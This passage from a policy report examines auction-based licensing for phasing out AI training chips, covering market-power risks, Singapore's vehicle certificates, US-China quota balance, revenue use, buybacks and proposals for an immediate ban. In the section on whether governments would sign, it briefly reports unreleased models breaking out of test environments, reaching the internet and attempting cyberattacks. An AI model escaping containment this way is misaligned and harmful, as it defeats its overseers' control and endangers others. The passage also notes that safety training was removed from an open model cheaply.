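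A reserve price, the lowest price the authority will accept, is a simpler remedy. With a reserve of $2,000, A's cut would lower the price only to $2,000 and A would gain $500 million, less than it earns by bidding honestly. Any reserve above $1,600 would make the cut less profitable than honest bidding in this example. If the authority sets the reserve too high, some licences go unsold and their chips retire early. This doesn't harm safety, but it may leave users short of AI services. *Redesigning Spectrum Licenses* (Milgrom, Weyl and Zhang, 2017) suggests a reserve that rises with the number of licences sold. A chip authority could likewise set a higher reserve for the last part of each quarter's supply.

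Limits on holdings are also common. The US Treasury limits each bidder to 35% of an issue, including what the bidder already holds from trading before the auction. In the chip example, a 35% limit would allow A and B 262,500 licences each. C would get its 200,000, D would get the last 25,000, and the price would be $1,500. The limit would cost the authority as much revenue as A's manoeuvre did, and the licences would be worth slightly less to the companies that held them. The reasons to have a limit anyway are safety and stopping any company from cornering the market.

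The authority could also attract more bidders by letting developers that rent their chips, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, buy licences directly. Those developers could then take their licences to whichever cloud company offered the best terms, but the authority would have to vet more buyers.

### Buying licences to shut out a rival

In *Market Power and Transferable Property Rights* (1984), Robert Hahn showed that a dominant company in a permit market buys too few permits if it needs more, to keep the price down, and sells too few if it starts with a surplus, to keep the price up. In *Exclusionary Manipulation of Markets for Pollution Rights* (1989), Walter Misiolek and Harold Elder added that a company may buy more permits than it can use in order to raise a competitor's costs.

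In the worked auction, A could cheaply keep C from getting any licences by asking for 450,000. The price would stay at $2,500, so A would spend $125 million on 50,000 licences it didn't need. If C's customers then moved to A, an extra profit of about $313 on each of A's 400,000 working chips would cover the cost.

Goeree, Offerman and Sloof, in *Demand Reduction and Preemptive Bidding in Multiunit License Auctions*, ran experiments in which established companies could either bid for fewer licences to keep prices low (demand reduction) or bid high to keep a newcomer out (preemptive bidding). In the ascending auction, demand reduction was common even when the newcomer's entry hurt the established companies. Demand reduction may therefore be the more likely problem, although an AI company might pay much more to exclude a rival than the participants in an experiment would.

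A use-it-or-lose-it rule would make it more expensive to buy licences just to keep them from rivals. A licence would lapse if its holder did not assign it to a running chip within, say, 60 days. A company could still hold on to its licences by running, for example, 50,000 GPUs on trivial work, but it would have to own the GPUs and pay for their electricity.

### Timing, state-owned bidders and resale

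Quarterly auctions suit the staggered licences because an operator whose licences are spread evenly over the eight expiry dates has to replace only an eighth of them at a time, so one bad bid cannot put it out of business. With yearly auctions, half its licences would be at stake each time. Weekly auctions would reduce the damage from each mistake further, but would give colluding companies more chances to signal to one another and to punish any company that stopped cooperating.

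State-owned companies need special treatment because they may not have to earn back what they pay for licences. Several companies with the same government owner could also each buy up to the holding limit, so the authority should treat all companies under one government's control as a single bidder. Private companies that depend on government contracts would be harder to classify. Dividing the cap between countries before the auction would prevent a government from using its companies to buy another country's share.

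Resale would let companies correct a poor result. After A's demand reduction, C could sell A the 150,000 licences for $3,250 apiece, and each company would gain $112.5 million. This would bring A's total gain to $737.5 million, so the prospect of resale makes demand reduction more tempting. But C might bid above $2,500 in the hope of selling to A later, which would make demand reduction harder to carry out.

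Exchanges are already preparing to trade computing power. *The AI Boom Needs a Market for Compute* (Salmon, 2025) describes a plan by Auctionomics, Nobel laureate Paul Milgrom's company, and OneChronos, which builds exchanges. Under the plan, buyers could bid for alternatives, such as a few hours on new chips or more hours on old ones. *AI compute has a governance problem* (Gupta) reports that three regulated exchanges have announced financial contracts on computing power. Similar contracts would let licensed operators insure against a jump in licence prices, but only approved operators should hold the licences themselves.

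### Licences with a self-declared price

Weyl and Zhang (2022), in *Depreciating Licenses*, argue that no existing type of licence both encourages holders to invest and lets in newcomers who could make better use of the resource. Long licences do only the first, and short licences only the second. They propose a licence that does not expire. The holder declares a value, pays a percentage of it each period, and must sell the licence to anyone who offers that value. Milgrom, Weyl and Zhang suggest 10–20% a year for radio spectrum.

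Suppose a licence is worth $5,000 to an operator and the yearly fee is 15% of the value the operator declares. Declaring the full $5,000 would cost $750 a year. Declaring $3,000 would save $300 a year, but a competitor could then force a sale at that price, $2,000 below what the licence is worth to the operator. Declaring $10,000 would make a forced sale unlikely but cost $1,500 a year.

The expected gain from declaring a value V is

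G(V) = q(V) × (V − v) − τV

Here v is what the licence is worth to the operator, q(V) is the chance that someone will buy it at the declared price V during the year, and τ is the fee rate. When V equals v, raising V by a dollar changes the operator's gain by q(v) − τ. The operator therefore does best by declaring the true value if the fee rate equals the chance of a sale at that value. If that chance is 15% and the fee is only 10%, the operator gains by declaring more than the licence is worth.

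Milgrom, Weyl and Zhang also describe a version that fits into ordinary auctions. Every three years the regulator auctions the licences again, and the current holder gets a credit for its remaining stake. If the stake shrinks by 10% a year, a holder who wins pays 30% of the final price, and one who loses receives 70% of it.

For chips, the forced sale would be a strong defence against exclusion. If A left 50,000 licences idle, C could buy them at the price A had declared, unless A declared a high value and paid a high fee. The authority would also know which licences were worth least to their holders and could retire those first.

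The design protects investment, but a phase-out gives operators little reason to invest in training-capable chips. The phase-out needs investment in inference-only chips, which require no licence. A right to buy at a posted price would also let a government planning a breakout collect licences much faster than it could in quarterly auctions. Only approved operators within their holding limits could have that right.

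Holders of permanent licences would also expect compensation each time the cap fell. Spectrum regulators have faced this problem. Milgrom and colleagues recall that when the United States wanted television frequencies for other uses, it needed a 2012 law that let the regulator move stations to other channels if they refused to sell. Fixed terms suit a phase-out better. The authority could still add a self-declared price to a two-year licence if hoarding became a problem.

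### Singapore's vehicle certificates

The closest working example of such a market is Singapore's system for limiting cars. Anyone who wants to register a vehicle must first win a Certificate of Entitlement, which lasts ten years. The Land Transport Authority holds auctions twice a month. Bidders can see the current price and raise their bids until the auction closes. According to DollarsAndSense, a personal finance site, all winners pay the highest unsuccessful bid plus one dollar. This is uniform pricing, as in the worked example, but with open bidding.

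Several of the rules address problems that a chip authority would also face. Private buyers may submit only one bid per auction. A winner who does not register a car within six months loses the certificate and the deposit. Nobody can transfer a car certificate. After ten years, the owner either takes the car off the road or renews the certificate without bidding, at the average price of the last three months. A chip authority could copy the deadline for use but not the automatic right to renew, which would let owners keep their chips for as long as they were willing to pay.

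Singapore's quota keeps the number of vehicles roughly constant. Each quarter's supply comes mainly from certificates for vehicles that owners took off the road in the previous twelve months, according to LTA's *Certificate of Entitlement (COEs) Quota for May 2026 to July 2026* (2026). Supply still varies a lot, because many new cars in one year lead to many expiries a decade later. The quota for November 2023 to January 2024 was 12,774, according to LTA's *Certificate of Entitlement (COE) Quota for November 2023 to January 2024* (2023). Three years later it was 19,298, according to Wong's *COE quota* (2026).

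Regulators have also moved supply between periods. The 12,774 certificates included 1,895 that LTA had brought forward from the next expected peak, and three weeks later it added another 1,614 (LTA, *Further Increases in COE Quota for Categories A, B and C*, 2023). A chip authority would be tempted to do the same during a shortage. Singapore can bring certificates forward without changing the long-run number of cars, but extra chip licences would push the stock above the cap until they expired.

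Prices have risen a great deal. The table shows prices, not adjusted for inflation, from one auction for smaller cars (Category A) in each of three years. The figures come from Motorist (2006), OneShift's *Results of May 2016 First Open Bidding Exercise for Certificates Of Entitlement* (2016) and LTA's *COE Open Bidding* (2026).

| Auction | Certificates on offer | Bids | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
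| December 2006 | 2,670 | 3,018 | S$12,200 |
| May 2016 | 2,218 | 3,446 | S$47,889 |
| June 2026 | 1,246 | 2,076 | S$126,009 |

The price of a Category A car licence in Singapore reached a record S$139,001 on 4 November 2026 (Hamzah 2026, *Cat A COE hits all-time high of S$139,001*). Two weeks later it had fallen 6.4% to S$130,100, and dealers said the record had frightened customers away (Wong 2026, *COE*). Small changes in the timetable also affect prices. In July, bidders had waited three weeks for an auction instead of the usual two, and the price rose 4.2% to what was then a record. Wong (2026, *Record Cat A COE*) also mentions buyers rushing to register electric cars before subsidies shrank. Chip auctions should therefore be evenly spaced, and governments should avoid changing related subsidies at short notice.

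The main complaint is about fairness. Samuel Chng's *COE system takes a hard look at itself on road to fairness* (2026), an article in The Straits Times, describes a parent who needs a car to combine childcare, work and an older relative's medical appointments. Singapore divides cars by engine size and power so that buyers of modest cars don't have to compete with buyers of luxury cars, but technology has made that division less meaningful. On 18 November, a certificate for a small car cost S$4,500 more than one for a large car.

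In October 2026 LTA proposed merging the two car categories and adding fees and rebates. Buyers of expensive cars could pay up to S$30,000 more than buyers of ordinary ones, according to CNA's *LTA proposes merging COE car categories, with fees and rebates* (2026). Anand's *COE review* (2026) reports that most of the public feedback supported the idea. But CNA's *Proposed S$15,000 COE surcharge too low to deter luxury car buyers* (2026) reports that some buyers of ordinary cars postponed their purchases during the consultation. A treaty authority that kept reopening its rules would distort bidding in the same way.

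Singapore shows that a government can run frequent auctions of expiring rights for decades, even when the rights cost more than many cars. Its auctions offer little evidence about market power, because there are many bidders and most want only one certificate. Singapore has also never tried to reduce the number of cars to zero.

### Price swings in carbon and spectrum sales

Prices can vary just as much when the buyers are large companies. In 2000, European governments auctioned licences for third-generation mobile networks. Klemperer reports that Britain raised about €650 per inhabitant and Switzerland about €20. In the Swiss sale, only four bidders remained for four licences, and the government had set a very low reserve price. Chip auctions with few bidders would also risk low prices.

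Expiry makes price swings worse. Early in the European Union's carbon market, allowances fell from about €30 a tonne to almost nothing because companies could not carry leftover allowances from the first period, which ended in 2007, into the second. Unused chip licences would lapse too, so even a small surplus could push the price down to the reserve price.

A shortage of permits can do more damage. Companies in the Los Angeles area trade permits for nitrogen oxides, a cause of smog, under the RECLAIM programme, and they cannot save permits for later years. During California's electricity crisis in 2000, power stations ran more than expected, and many had not yet installed pollution controls. The average permit price rose about ninefold, to some $39,000 a ton. In 2001 the regulator took the large power stations out of the market and let them pay a fee instead. If inference-only chips were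 late, cloud companies would ask for a similar exemption.

Some carbon markets limit such spikes by selling extra permits when the price passes a set level. Extra chip licences would exceed the cap, but the authority could hold back part of the normal supply instead. It might offer 700,000 licences each quarter and release the other 50,000 only if the price went above, say, $6,000. If the price stayed lower, the authority would never issue them, and the stock would fall slightly faster than planned.

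## Dividing the cap between countries and spending the revenue

A global cap on training-capable chips leaves open which countries may run them. Governments would have to agree how to divide the cap before the first auction, because the division determines how much computing power the United States and China keep during the phase-out and who receives the licence revenue.

### Four ways to divide the cap

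The simplest method is a single world auction. Any approved operator could bid, and the treaty authority would keep the revenue. If each sale raised $1.875 billion, as in the earlier example, four sales a year would raise $7.5 billion. If American operators bought 72% of the licences, matching the US share of recently added computing power, they would pay the authority $5.4 billion a year, and the US government would receive none of it. The treaty would not guarantee Chinese companies any licences, though they could buy as many as they could afford.

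Under national quotas, each country would get a fixed share of the cap, and its government would auction the licences at home and keep the money. Every government would know in advance how many chips its rivals may run. But licences could not move between countries to the operators who value them most. Suppose a licence is worth $4,000 to an American operator and $1,500 to an operator elsewhere. Moving 10,000 licences to the United States would create $25 million in value, but it would also add 10,000 units to the American stock. A treaty could allow such sales on the condition that the other large members consent.

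Quotas also cause problems if they exceed the number of chips a country has. The Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, gave Russia and Ukraine emission allowances based on their 1990 output, before much of their heavy industry collapsed. Both could sell the surplus without cutting emissions. If China received 4 million licences but had only 1 million chips, it would either sell the 3 million spare licences abroad or import GPUs during the phase-out.

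Governments could instead give the licences free to the companies that already own the chips. This would weaken the owners' opposition, but it would be expensive. At the earlier illustrative values of $5,000 for the first year and $2,500 for the second, the 10 million staggered licences issued on the first day would be worth up to $48 billion to their holders. The five largest owners, with about 71% of the world's AI computing power, would receive about $34 billion of that. The owners' customers might gain nothing. In the early years of the European Union's carbon market, power companies received most of their allowances free, and many still added the allowances' value to electricity prices.

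Free licences would also encourage companies to buy more chips while governments were still negotiating. To prevent this, the treaty would have to base each company's share on the chips it owned at some earlier date.

Countries with little computing power would get little from any of these methods, so the treaty could reserve, say, 5% of the cap for them. That would be 500,000 units at the start, or 5,000 each for 100 countries. The danger would be small, because 5,000 H100s would need nearly eight years for a training run the size of Grok 4's. The benefit would also be small, because these countries would have to either buy chips they must give up within five years or lease their licences to foreign cloud companies. Inference-only chips, which need no licence, would help them for longer, and licence revenue could pay for some of these chips.

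### The balance between the United States and China

Suppose the treaty uses national quotas and every quota falls by the same percentage. The United States starts with 72% of a 10-million-unit cap and China with 10%. The last two columns show how long each country would take to complete a training run the size of Grok 4's if it used all its licensed chips, on the same assumptions as before.

| Time | World cap (million units) | US quota (million) | Chinese quota (million) | US run (days) | Chinese run (days) |
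|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 | 7.20 | 1.00 | 2 | 14 |
| End of year 2 | 6 | 4.32 | 0.60 | 3 | 24 |
| End of year 4 | 2 | 1.44 | 0.20 | 10 | 72 |
| Middle of year 5 | 1 | 0.72 | 0.10 | 20 | 144 |

Late in year four, China would fall below the earlier safety threshold of about 240,000 units, which assumes that other states respond within two months. The United States would fall below it about a year later. During the year between, the United States could complete a forbidden training run before anyone stopped it, while China could not.

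Chinese negotiators might therefore ask to keep 1 million units until the American quota has fallen to the same level. If the American quota reached 1 million at the end of year four and both quotas then fell to zero together, neither country would have this advantage at the end. But the United States would have given up more than 6 million units before China gave up any.

Fixed ratios have broken treaties before. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited American, British and Japanese battleships in the ratio 5:5:3. Many Japanese naval officers resented the lower share, and in 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave.

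China has more to gain from a cap than its present share suggests, because its chipmakers are far behind American ones. The Hudson Institute cites estimates by the Institute for Progress, another think tank, that the United States would produce about 6.89 million B300-equivalents in 2026 (the B300 is a recent Nvidia chip), while Huawei, China's leading AI chipmaker, would produce 62,000 to 160,000. American output would therefore be roughly 43 to 111 times Huawei's, and the United States would lose far more future capacity than China under a treaty that stopped production. But the treaty would also shut down an industry that the Chinese government is trying hard to build.

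### Chips in one country, users in another

A quota needs a rule for chips that a company rents from abroad. The US government faced this problem in November 2026, when it restricted exports to data centres that provide "significant volumes" of computing capacity to companies from countries under American arms embargoes, including China (ChinaTechNews.com, *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China*, 2026). According to Wang's *U.S. to Clamp Down On AI Chip Loophole* (2026), the rule gives the Commerce Secretary wide discretion over which buyers need more safeguards.

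Other governments would not accept such discretion in a treaty, so the treaty would need a fixed test. For breakout risk, the chip's location matters most, because a government can seize chips on its own territory whoever owns them. But a foreign tenant could secretly train a model until the host noticed. The treaty could count every chip against the host country's quota and limit how much capacity tenants from any one foreign country may rent.

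### The 2025 diffusion rule

The United States came close to imposing national chip quotas in 2025. In its last days, the Biden administration published the AI diffusion rule, which divided the world into three groups. Close allies could buy American chips almost freely, while countries under arms embargoes, such as China and Russia, could buy none. The rest fell into a large middle group. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), each of these countries could import up to 50,000 H100-equivalents from 2025 to 2027, or twice as many if its government signed an agreement with the United States.

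A country with 50,000 H100s would need about 288 days to do a training run the size of Grok 4's. The caps would therefore have allowed a good deal of commercial use while keeping the largest training runs elsewhere.

The country caps also had gaps. A company in the middle group of countries could buy about 1,700 H100s a year without a licence, and the Carnegie Endowment warned that a buyer could set up several shell companies to get more. Thirty companies could have bought 51,000, more than a country's cap. Carnegie's report recommended cutting the allowance to about 300, then doubling it each year for three years as chips improved. A treaty authority could avoid this problem by requiring a licence for every data-centre chip, however few a company owns.

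Large cloud companies that met strict security standards could exceed the national caps. They could place up to 7% of their AI computing power in any one middle-group country and up to 25% in the whole group, so a big enough company could put far more than 50,000 H100-equivalents in one country.

The equal caps also ignored population, so India, with more than 1.4 billion people, got the same cap as countries with a few million. India and Israel complained about being left out of the favoured group. The Carnegie Endowment suggested a larger allocation for India and a clearer way for countries to move up. It also warned against bargaining with each country separately, because American officials lacked the staff for dozens of negotiations. One deal between Microsoft and G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates, had taken months. This is a reason for a chip treaty to set quotas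 by a formula, perhaps one that combines a country's existing chips with its population.

Donald Trump's administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, so the caps were never tested. They would have been much easier to introduce than treaty quotas because the United States needed no other country's consent, set no limit on its own chips and did not ask anyone to give up chips they already had.

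### Would governments sign?

In September 2026, the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI called for slower development of the most capable AI. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) links the calls to incidents in which unreleased models broke out of their test environments, reached the internet and attempted cyberattacks. Leaders at Google also supported a coordinated slowdown, according to *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026).

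Trump rejected a proposed AI slowdown within days, saying that America must stay ahead of China. *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that the executive who proposed the slowdown conceded that a verifiable limit might not be achievable. On 14 September, Trump wrote that the only guardrail the country needed was a "STRONG AND SMART" president. The same day, a spokesperson for China's Foreign Ministry called the American debate "fear-mongering". Forlini (2026) reports both statements in the Fortune article *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting*, and also describes Chinese suspicion that a slowdown was meant to preserve the American lead.

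In July, China launched its own international organisation for AI cooperation. Its president, Xi Jinping, later used a summit of the BRICS group of emerging economies to propose a Chinese-led network for open-source AI. Euronews (2026) doubts that a country that is catching up, as China is, would agree to slow down. According to Stanford University's AI Index, the best American model led the best Chinese one by only 2.7% in March 2026.

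The two governments have since agreed on smaller steps. At a summit in Washington in late September, they decided to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that they also planned a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was to meet by November.

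Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi wanted AI to remain under human control (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). They did agree that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The next day Trump said the two countries would adopt "joint guardrails". In *Trump on superintelligence*, jacquesthibs (2026) found little further detail in China's record of the meeting. The post also discusses a November essay in *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, which warned that AI could threaten human survival but did not call for a slowdown.

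None of these agreements limits chips or training. The leaders are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, but a chip phase-out would go far beyond anything they have announced.

Salib and Goldstein argue that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. They want the United States to threaten to throttle China's AI development, so that China has a reason to accept limits on both sides. The Council on Foreign Relations also thinks China is much less likely to accept limits on its AI development than it was to accept the 2024 agreement to keep nuclear decisions in human hands. It notes that the United States and the Soviet Union signed their first agreements on crisis communications and nuclear testing only after the Cuban Missile Crisis, and Chinese leaders have had no comparable scare.

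Export controls, the obvious way to carry out Salib and Goldstein's threat, may have limited effect. The United States has allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chip to China since January 2026, with a 25% charge. The Washington Times reported in May that no sales had gone through, and in November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent still spoke of a "paucity of orders". *Despite Huang Scandal, US-China AI Safety Dialogue Still Seems on Track* (MacCarthy, 2026) explains that Chinese officials would rather have weaker chips for a time than depend permanently on the United States. MacCarthy thinks export controls only speed up China's move to self-sufficiency.

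Bessent thinks China's own chips are probably many years behind. If he is right, the threat would still matter, but it would weaken as Chinese chips improved. American policy is also unsettled. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December 2026, describes a choice between making deals with China and strictly enforcing chip controls, but says something in between is more likely.

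A cap that falls to zero partly answers the objection about second place, because in the end neither country has any training-capable chips. The United States would still lead in finished models, by a small margin, and in designing and making chips, by a large one. Chinese negotiators would therefore probably care most about inference-only chips. If American companies made the best ones and the US government could block their export, China would be exchanging one form of dependence for another. A treaty might need to guarantee China a supply of these chips or let it build its own under inspection.

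### What the revenue could pay for

The treaty authority would need money for inspectors, chip registers and storage sites. The closest comparison is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. Its regular budget is a little over €400 million a year, and more than a third of that goes to nuclear verification. A chip authority of the same size would cost about $500 million a year, or a fifteenth of the illustrative licence revenue.

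Some of the rest could go to poorer countries. Christoph proposes spending permit revenue on auditors and on facilities for evaluating AI systems in countries that lack them. Countries could then recognise one another's audits, so a company would not need a separate audit in each country. This would also give the authority trained inspectors from outside the United States and China.

Inference-only chips would cost more. In the earlier licence example, buying and running one cost $6,000 a year, so $1 billion would provide about 167,000 of them for a year.

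Buybacks would be far more expensive than either. Buying 2 million used chips at $12,000 each would cost $24 billion, more than three years of revenue at the initial rate. Revenue would also fall as the authority sold fewer licences. At a constant price of $2,500 per licence, it would take in $7.5 billion in each of the first two years, $2.5 billion in each of the next two and nothing in the fifth. The $20 billion total would not cover the first 2 million chips.

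But owners may not need that much. On the earlier figures, an operator that replaces a GPU with an inference-only chip a year before its licence ends loses about $5,000. After the licence expires, the GPU has no lawful use, and the refundable deposit already gives the owner a reason to hand it in. Buybacks would be most useful early in the schedule, when owners still have valuable licences, and for chips that might otherwise reach the black market. Some proposals for immediate removal, such as the AI researcher David Krueger's, also include buybacks. Under either approach, only chips registered before the treaty should qualify, or people would make chips to sell to the authority.

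### How a reverse auction works

In a reverse auction, the buyer states how much it wants, each owner names the lowest payment it will accept, and the buyer takes the cheapest offers first. Suppose the authority wants to retire 300,000 chips:

| Owner | Chips offered | Lowest payment per chip | Chips bought |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 100,000 | $4,000 | 100,000 |
| F | 150,000 | $7,000 | 150,000 |
| G | 100,000 | $9,000 | 50,000 |
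| H | 100,000 | $14,000 | 0 |

With uniform pricing, every seller receives the price of the lowest rejected offer. Here that is G's offer of $9,000 per chip for its other 50,000 chips, so the authority pays $2.7 billion. The fixed price of $12,000 per chip would have cost $3.6 billion.

A large owner can raise the price by offering fewer chips, just as a large bidder can lower the price of licences by asking for fewer. If F offers only 100,000 chips, the authority has to buy all of G's, and the lowest rejected offer becomes H's $14,000. The authority's bill rises to $4.2 billion, and F's gain increases from $300 million to $700 million. A maximum price would prevent this. If the authority refused to pay more than $9,500 per chip, F would gain only $250 million by holding chips back, less than the $300 million it gains by offering them all.

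### Germany's hard-coal auctions

In 2020, Germany began using reverse auctions to close hard-coal power stations. Owners named a price per megawatt of capacity, and winners were paid what they had bid. The Federal Network Agency ranked the bids by price relative to the plant's past carbon dioxide emissions, so a plant with high emissions could win ahead of a cleaner one that asked for less. A chip authority could similarly rank offers by price per H100-equivalent and give priority to chips at very large sites.

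The first auction went well. The agency sought 4,000 megawatts and bought 4,788, for about €317 million. The maximum price was €165,000 per megawatt, but winners received about €66,000 on average, and the lowest winning bid was about €6,000. In the second auction, which sought 1,500 megawatts, no winner received more than €59,000 and one received nothing. An owner willing to close for nothing had probably planned to close anyway. The chip authority would likewise pay some owners for GPUs they were about to scrap.

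Competition then faded in the third auction, in 2021, when the agency sought about 2,481 megawatts but owners offered only 2,133. Every valid bid won, and the average payment rose to about €103,000. Several later auctions also attracted too few bids. The law limited payments by lowering the maximum price over time, to €89,000 in the last auction. It also allowed the agency to order closures without compensation in the later years if too few owners came forward. This design suits a chip phase-out, since owners who wait for a better offer would eventually lose their licences and get no payment.

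Some of the winning plants did not stay off the market. The Heyden power station, one of the first winners, stopped selling electricity at the start of 2021, but the grid operator soon needed it again and it went into reserve. When Russia cut gas supplies in 2022, the German government allowed coal plants in reserve to sell electricity again, and Heyden returned to the market along with Mehrum, a winner of the second auction.

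Being able to reverse the closures was useful for Germany but would be dangerous in a chip treaty. If AI services became scarce, governments would face similar pressure to release GPUs from sealed storage, and every GPU released could also be used to train models. The authority could remove that temptation by destroying the chips it buys.

### The US broadcast auction

In 2016 and 2017, the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) bought frequencies from television stations and sold them to mobile phone companies and other bidders. It started with high offers to the stations and lowered them round by round. A station could accept each lower price or drop out and keep broadcasting. The sale of the frequencies had to pay for the purchase. If it raised too little, the FCC reduced the amount of spectrum it wanted and tried again:

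| Stage | Spectrum to clear (MHz) | Cost of paying stations | Bids from buyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 126 | $86.4 billion | $23.1 billion |
| 2 | 114 | $54.6 billion | $21.5 billion |
| 3 | 108 | $40.3 billion | $19.7 billion |
| 4 | 84 | $10.1 billion | $19.8 billion |

The cost fell so steeply because the last few stations were by far the most expensive to clear. In the end, 175 stations shared about $10 billion, and one of them received $304 million. More than $7 billion went to the US Treasury. The process took a year, and nearly 1,000 stations that stayed on the air then had to change channels, which took until 2020.

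Concentrated ownership was again a problem. Before the auction, investment firms bought groups of stations in the same areas. The economists Ulrich Doraszelski, Katja Seim, Michael Sinkinson and Peichun Wang later showed that an owner of several stations could gain by keeping one out of the auction to raise the payment for the others. Chip ownership is far more concentrated than station ownership was, so a maximum price would be essential.

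The FCC could cover the cost of its buybacks by buying a third less spectrum than it first wanted. A treaty authority could not reduce its target in this way, because the cap sets the number of chips that must go. If licence sales did not cover the buybacks, the authority would have to lower the maximum price it offered and rely on licences expiring, or ask governments for the difference.

### Money after the last licence

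An authority funded by licence fees might not want the licences to end. Selling another 250,000 licences every quarter after year four would bring in $2.5 billion a year, five times the running costs of a body the size of the IAEA. The authority's staff would also know more than anyone else about whether the substitutes were ready, so their advice to delay the phase-out would be hard to challenge.

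Governments may be a larger part of the problem than the authority's staff. Most of the revenue would go to recipients such as national treasuries and poorer countries, whose governments would vote on any extension. The treaty could therefore fix the authority's budget regardless of revenue and let only member states change the schedule, by a large majority. Poorer countries could receive one-off grants for equipment and training, so that their governments did not come to depend on yearly payments. Letting each country auction its own quota would be riskier in this respect, because every finance ministry would have its own income to protect.

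Licence income will end when the cap reaches zero, but the authority will still have to look for hidden chips and inspect chip factories, perhaps for decades. An endowment could pay for this. At a return of 3% a year after inflation, providing $500 million a year would require about $16.7 billion, or five sixths of the $20 billion that the licences would raise. That would leave little for poorer countries and almost nothing for buybacks.

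The IAEA relies mainly on fixed contributions from its member states, with richer countries paying more. These do not depend on licence sales, but the United States pays about a quarter of the regular budget, and late payments have repeatedly left the agency short of cash. A country under suspicion could withhold its contribution just when inspectors needed the money. A smaller endowment would protect the inspectors from this. If the authority saved $8 billion from the first two years of auctions, it would earn about $240 million a year, which would cover roughly half its budget, and contributions could cover the rest. Governments that wanted large buybacks would have to pay for them from their own budgets.

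## The case for banning and removing the chips at once

Supporters of immediate removal want governments to take training-capable chips out of service without licences, auctions or a transition. The fullest proposal comes from David Krueger, a former Cambridge professor who helped set up the UK government's AI Safety Institute. He now runs Evitable, a group that campaigns against the race to build superintelligence. Krueger thinks human extinction is more likely than not on the present course. In April 2026 he proposed that governments dismantle the whole supply chain for AI computing, from the chips in data centres to the factories that make them.

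### What Krueger would close

Interviewed by Mattila in *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?*, Krueger said the simplest course would be to get rid of giant AI data centres, recent AI chips and advanced chip manufacturing. People would keep their phones and laptops.

Krueger thinks this is feasible because production depends on so few companies. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes nearly all of the most advanced chips. Its know-how is spread across its workforce, so no single employee could take it to China. Krueger puts Samsung and Intel perhaps a few years behind, and China's best chipmaker, SMIC, further back. TSMC depends on extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on chips. Only the Dutch company ASML makes them, with optics from Zeiss in Germany. A handful of allied governments could therefore stop most production. Inspectors could also find most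 of the existing chips, because data centres use so much power and cooling.

But these governments could not close China's own plants. SMIC makes Huawei's AI chips without EUV machines, so China would have to shut those lines itself. Krueger wants a treaty that lets countries check on one another. He expects other countries to follow if the United States and China agree. He sees the United States as the main obstacle because it is furthest ahead and racing hardest.

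Governments would buy out the companies they closed and pay, perhaps far above the market price, for any unaccounted-for chips people handed in. They might also have to monitor the industry's former specialists to stop anyone from restarting it in secret, which Krueger considers far short of mass surveillance.

He also argues that the plan gets weaker with every year of delay, because chipmaking technology spreads, freely downloadable models improve, and there are more chips for inspectors to miss. Rodriguez and Cox report that about 99% of the computing power relevant to AI is in large data centres that countries could declare. If inspectors missed the other 1%, that would be about 200,000 of the 20 million H100-equivalents that existed in early 2026, enough to complete a training run the size of Grok 4's in 72 days. If the stock reaches 50 million by the end of 2026, 1% would be 500,000,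 enough to complete the same run in 29 days.

### New chips and existing chips

Governments could ban the production of new chips while letting data centres keep running the ones they have. Knaan Harpaz (2026) proposes this in *We need a hardware moratorium now*. Governments would halt the production and sale of new accelerators for training clusters, using export controls on EUV machines and agreements with chip factories.

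Knaan Harpaz, a technology executive, bases his case on freely downloadable models, which trail the best closed ones by three to fifteen months. Researchers removed the safety training from one such model, Llama 3 70B, in under an hour for less than $2.50. He concludes that safety work at the leading companies provides only a short delay, and that limiting hardware is the only way to stop others from catching up.

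The moratorium would leave existing services running and researchers with enough computing power for years of safety work, but the stock of chips would shrink slowly. The table assumes that production stops at the end of 2026 with 50 million H100-equivalents in existence, and that every chip works for exactly five or exactly eight years.

| End of year | Working stock, five-year life (million) | Working stock, eight-year life (million) |
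|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 50 | 50 |
| 2029 | 43 | 50 |
| 2030 | 30 | 49 |
| 2031 | 0 | 48 |
| 2032 | 0 | 43 |
| 2033 | 0 | 30 |
| 2034 | 0 | 0 |

Real chips would fail more gradually, but little of this young stock would wear out in the first three years. Even with the shorter life, 60% would still work after four years, by which time the cap in the earlier five-year schedule would have fallen to a fifth of its starting level. The 30 million units still working could repeat Grok 4's training run in about half a day.

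Knaan Harpaz expects the moratorium to stop training runs from growing, and expects the most dangerous abilities to come from runs much larger than today's. But that limit would be very loose, since a tenth of a stock of 50 million chips could complete a run about 30 times the size of Grok 4's in 90 days. Harpaz concedes that existing chips might be enough for dangerous training and calls the moratorium necessary but perhaps not sufficient.

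A ban on operating chips could be quickly undone if the factories stayed open. At Broadcom's recent rate of about 2 million H100-equivalents a quarter, a government that left the treaty could replace the 160,000 needed for Grok 4's training run in about a week, plus installation time. Krueger therefore wants to ban chip production too. He expects that a violator would then need years to rebuild the factories, which would give other governments time to negotiate.

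The two writers also disagree about what governments can verify. Krueger thinks data centres are hard to hide, while Knaan Harpaz thinks they are easy to hide and that only chip factories are hard to hide. If Knaan Harpaz is right, inspectors could enforce a ban on making chips much more reliably than a ban on running them. The largest data centres are certainly easy to spot, so the doubt is mainly about small ones.

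### One rule instead of a market

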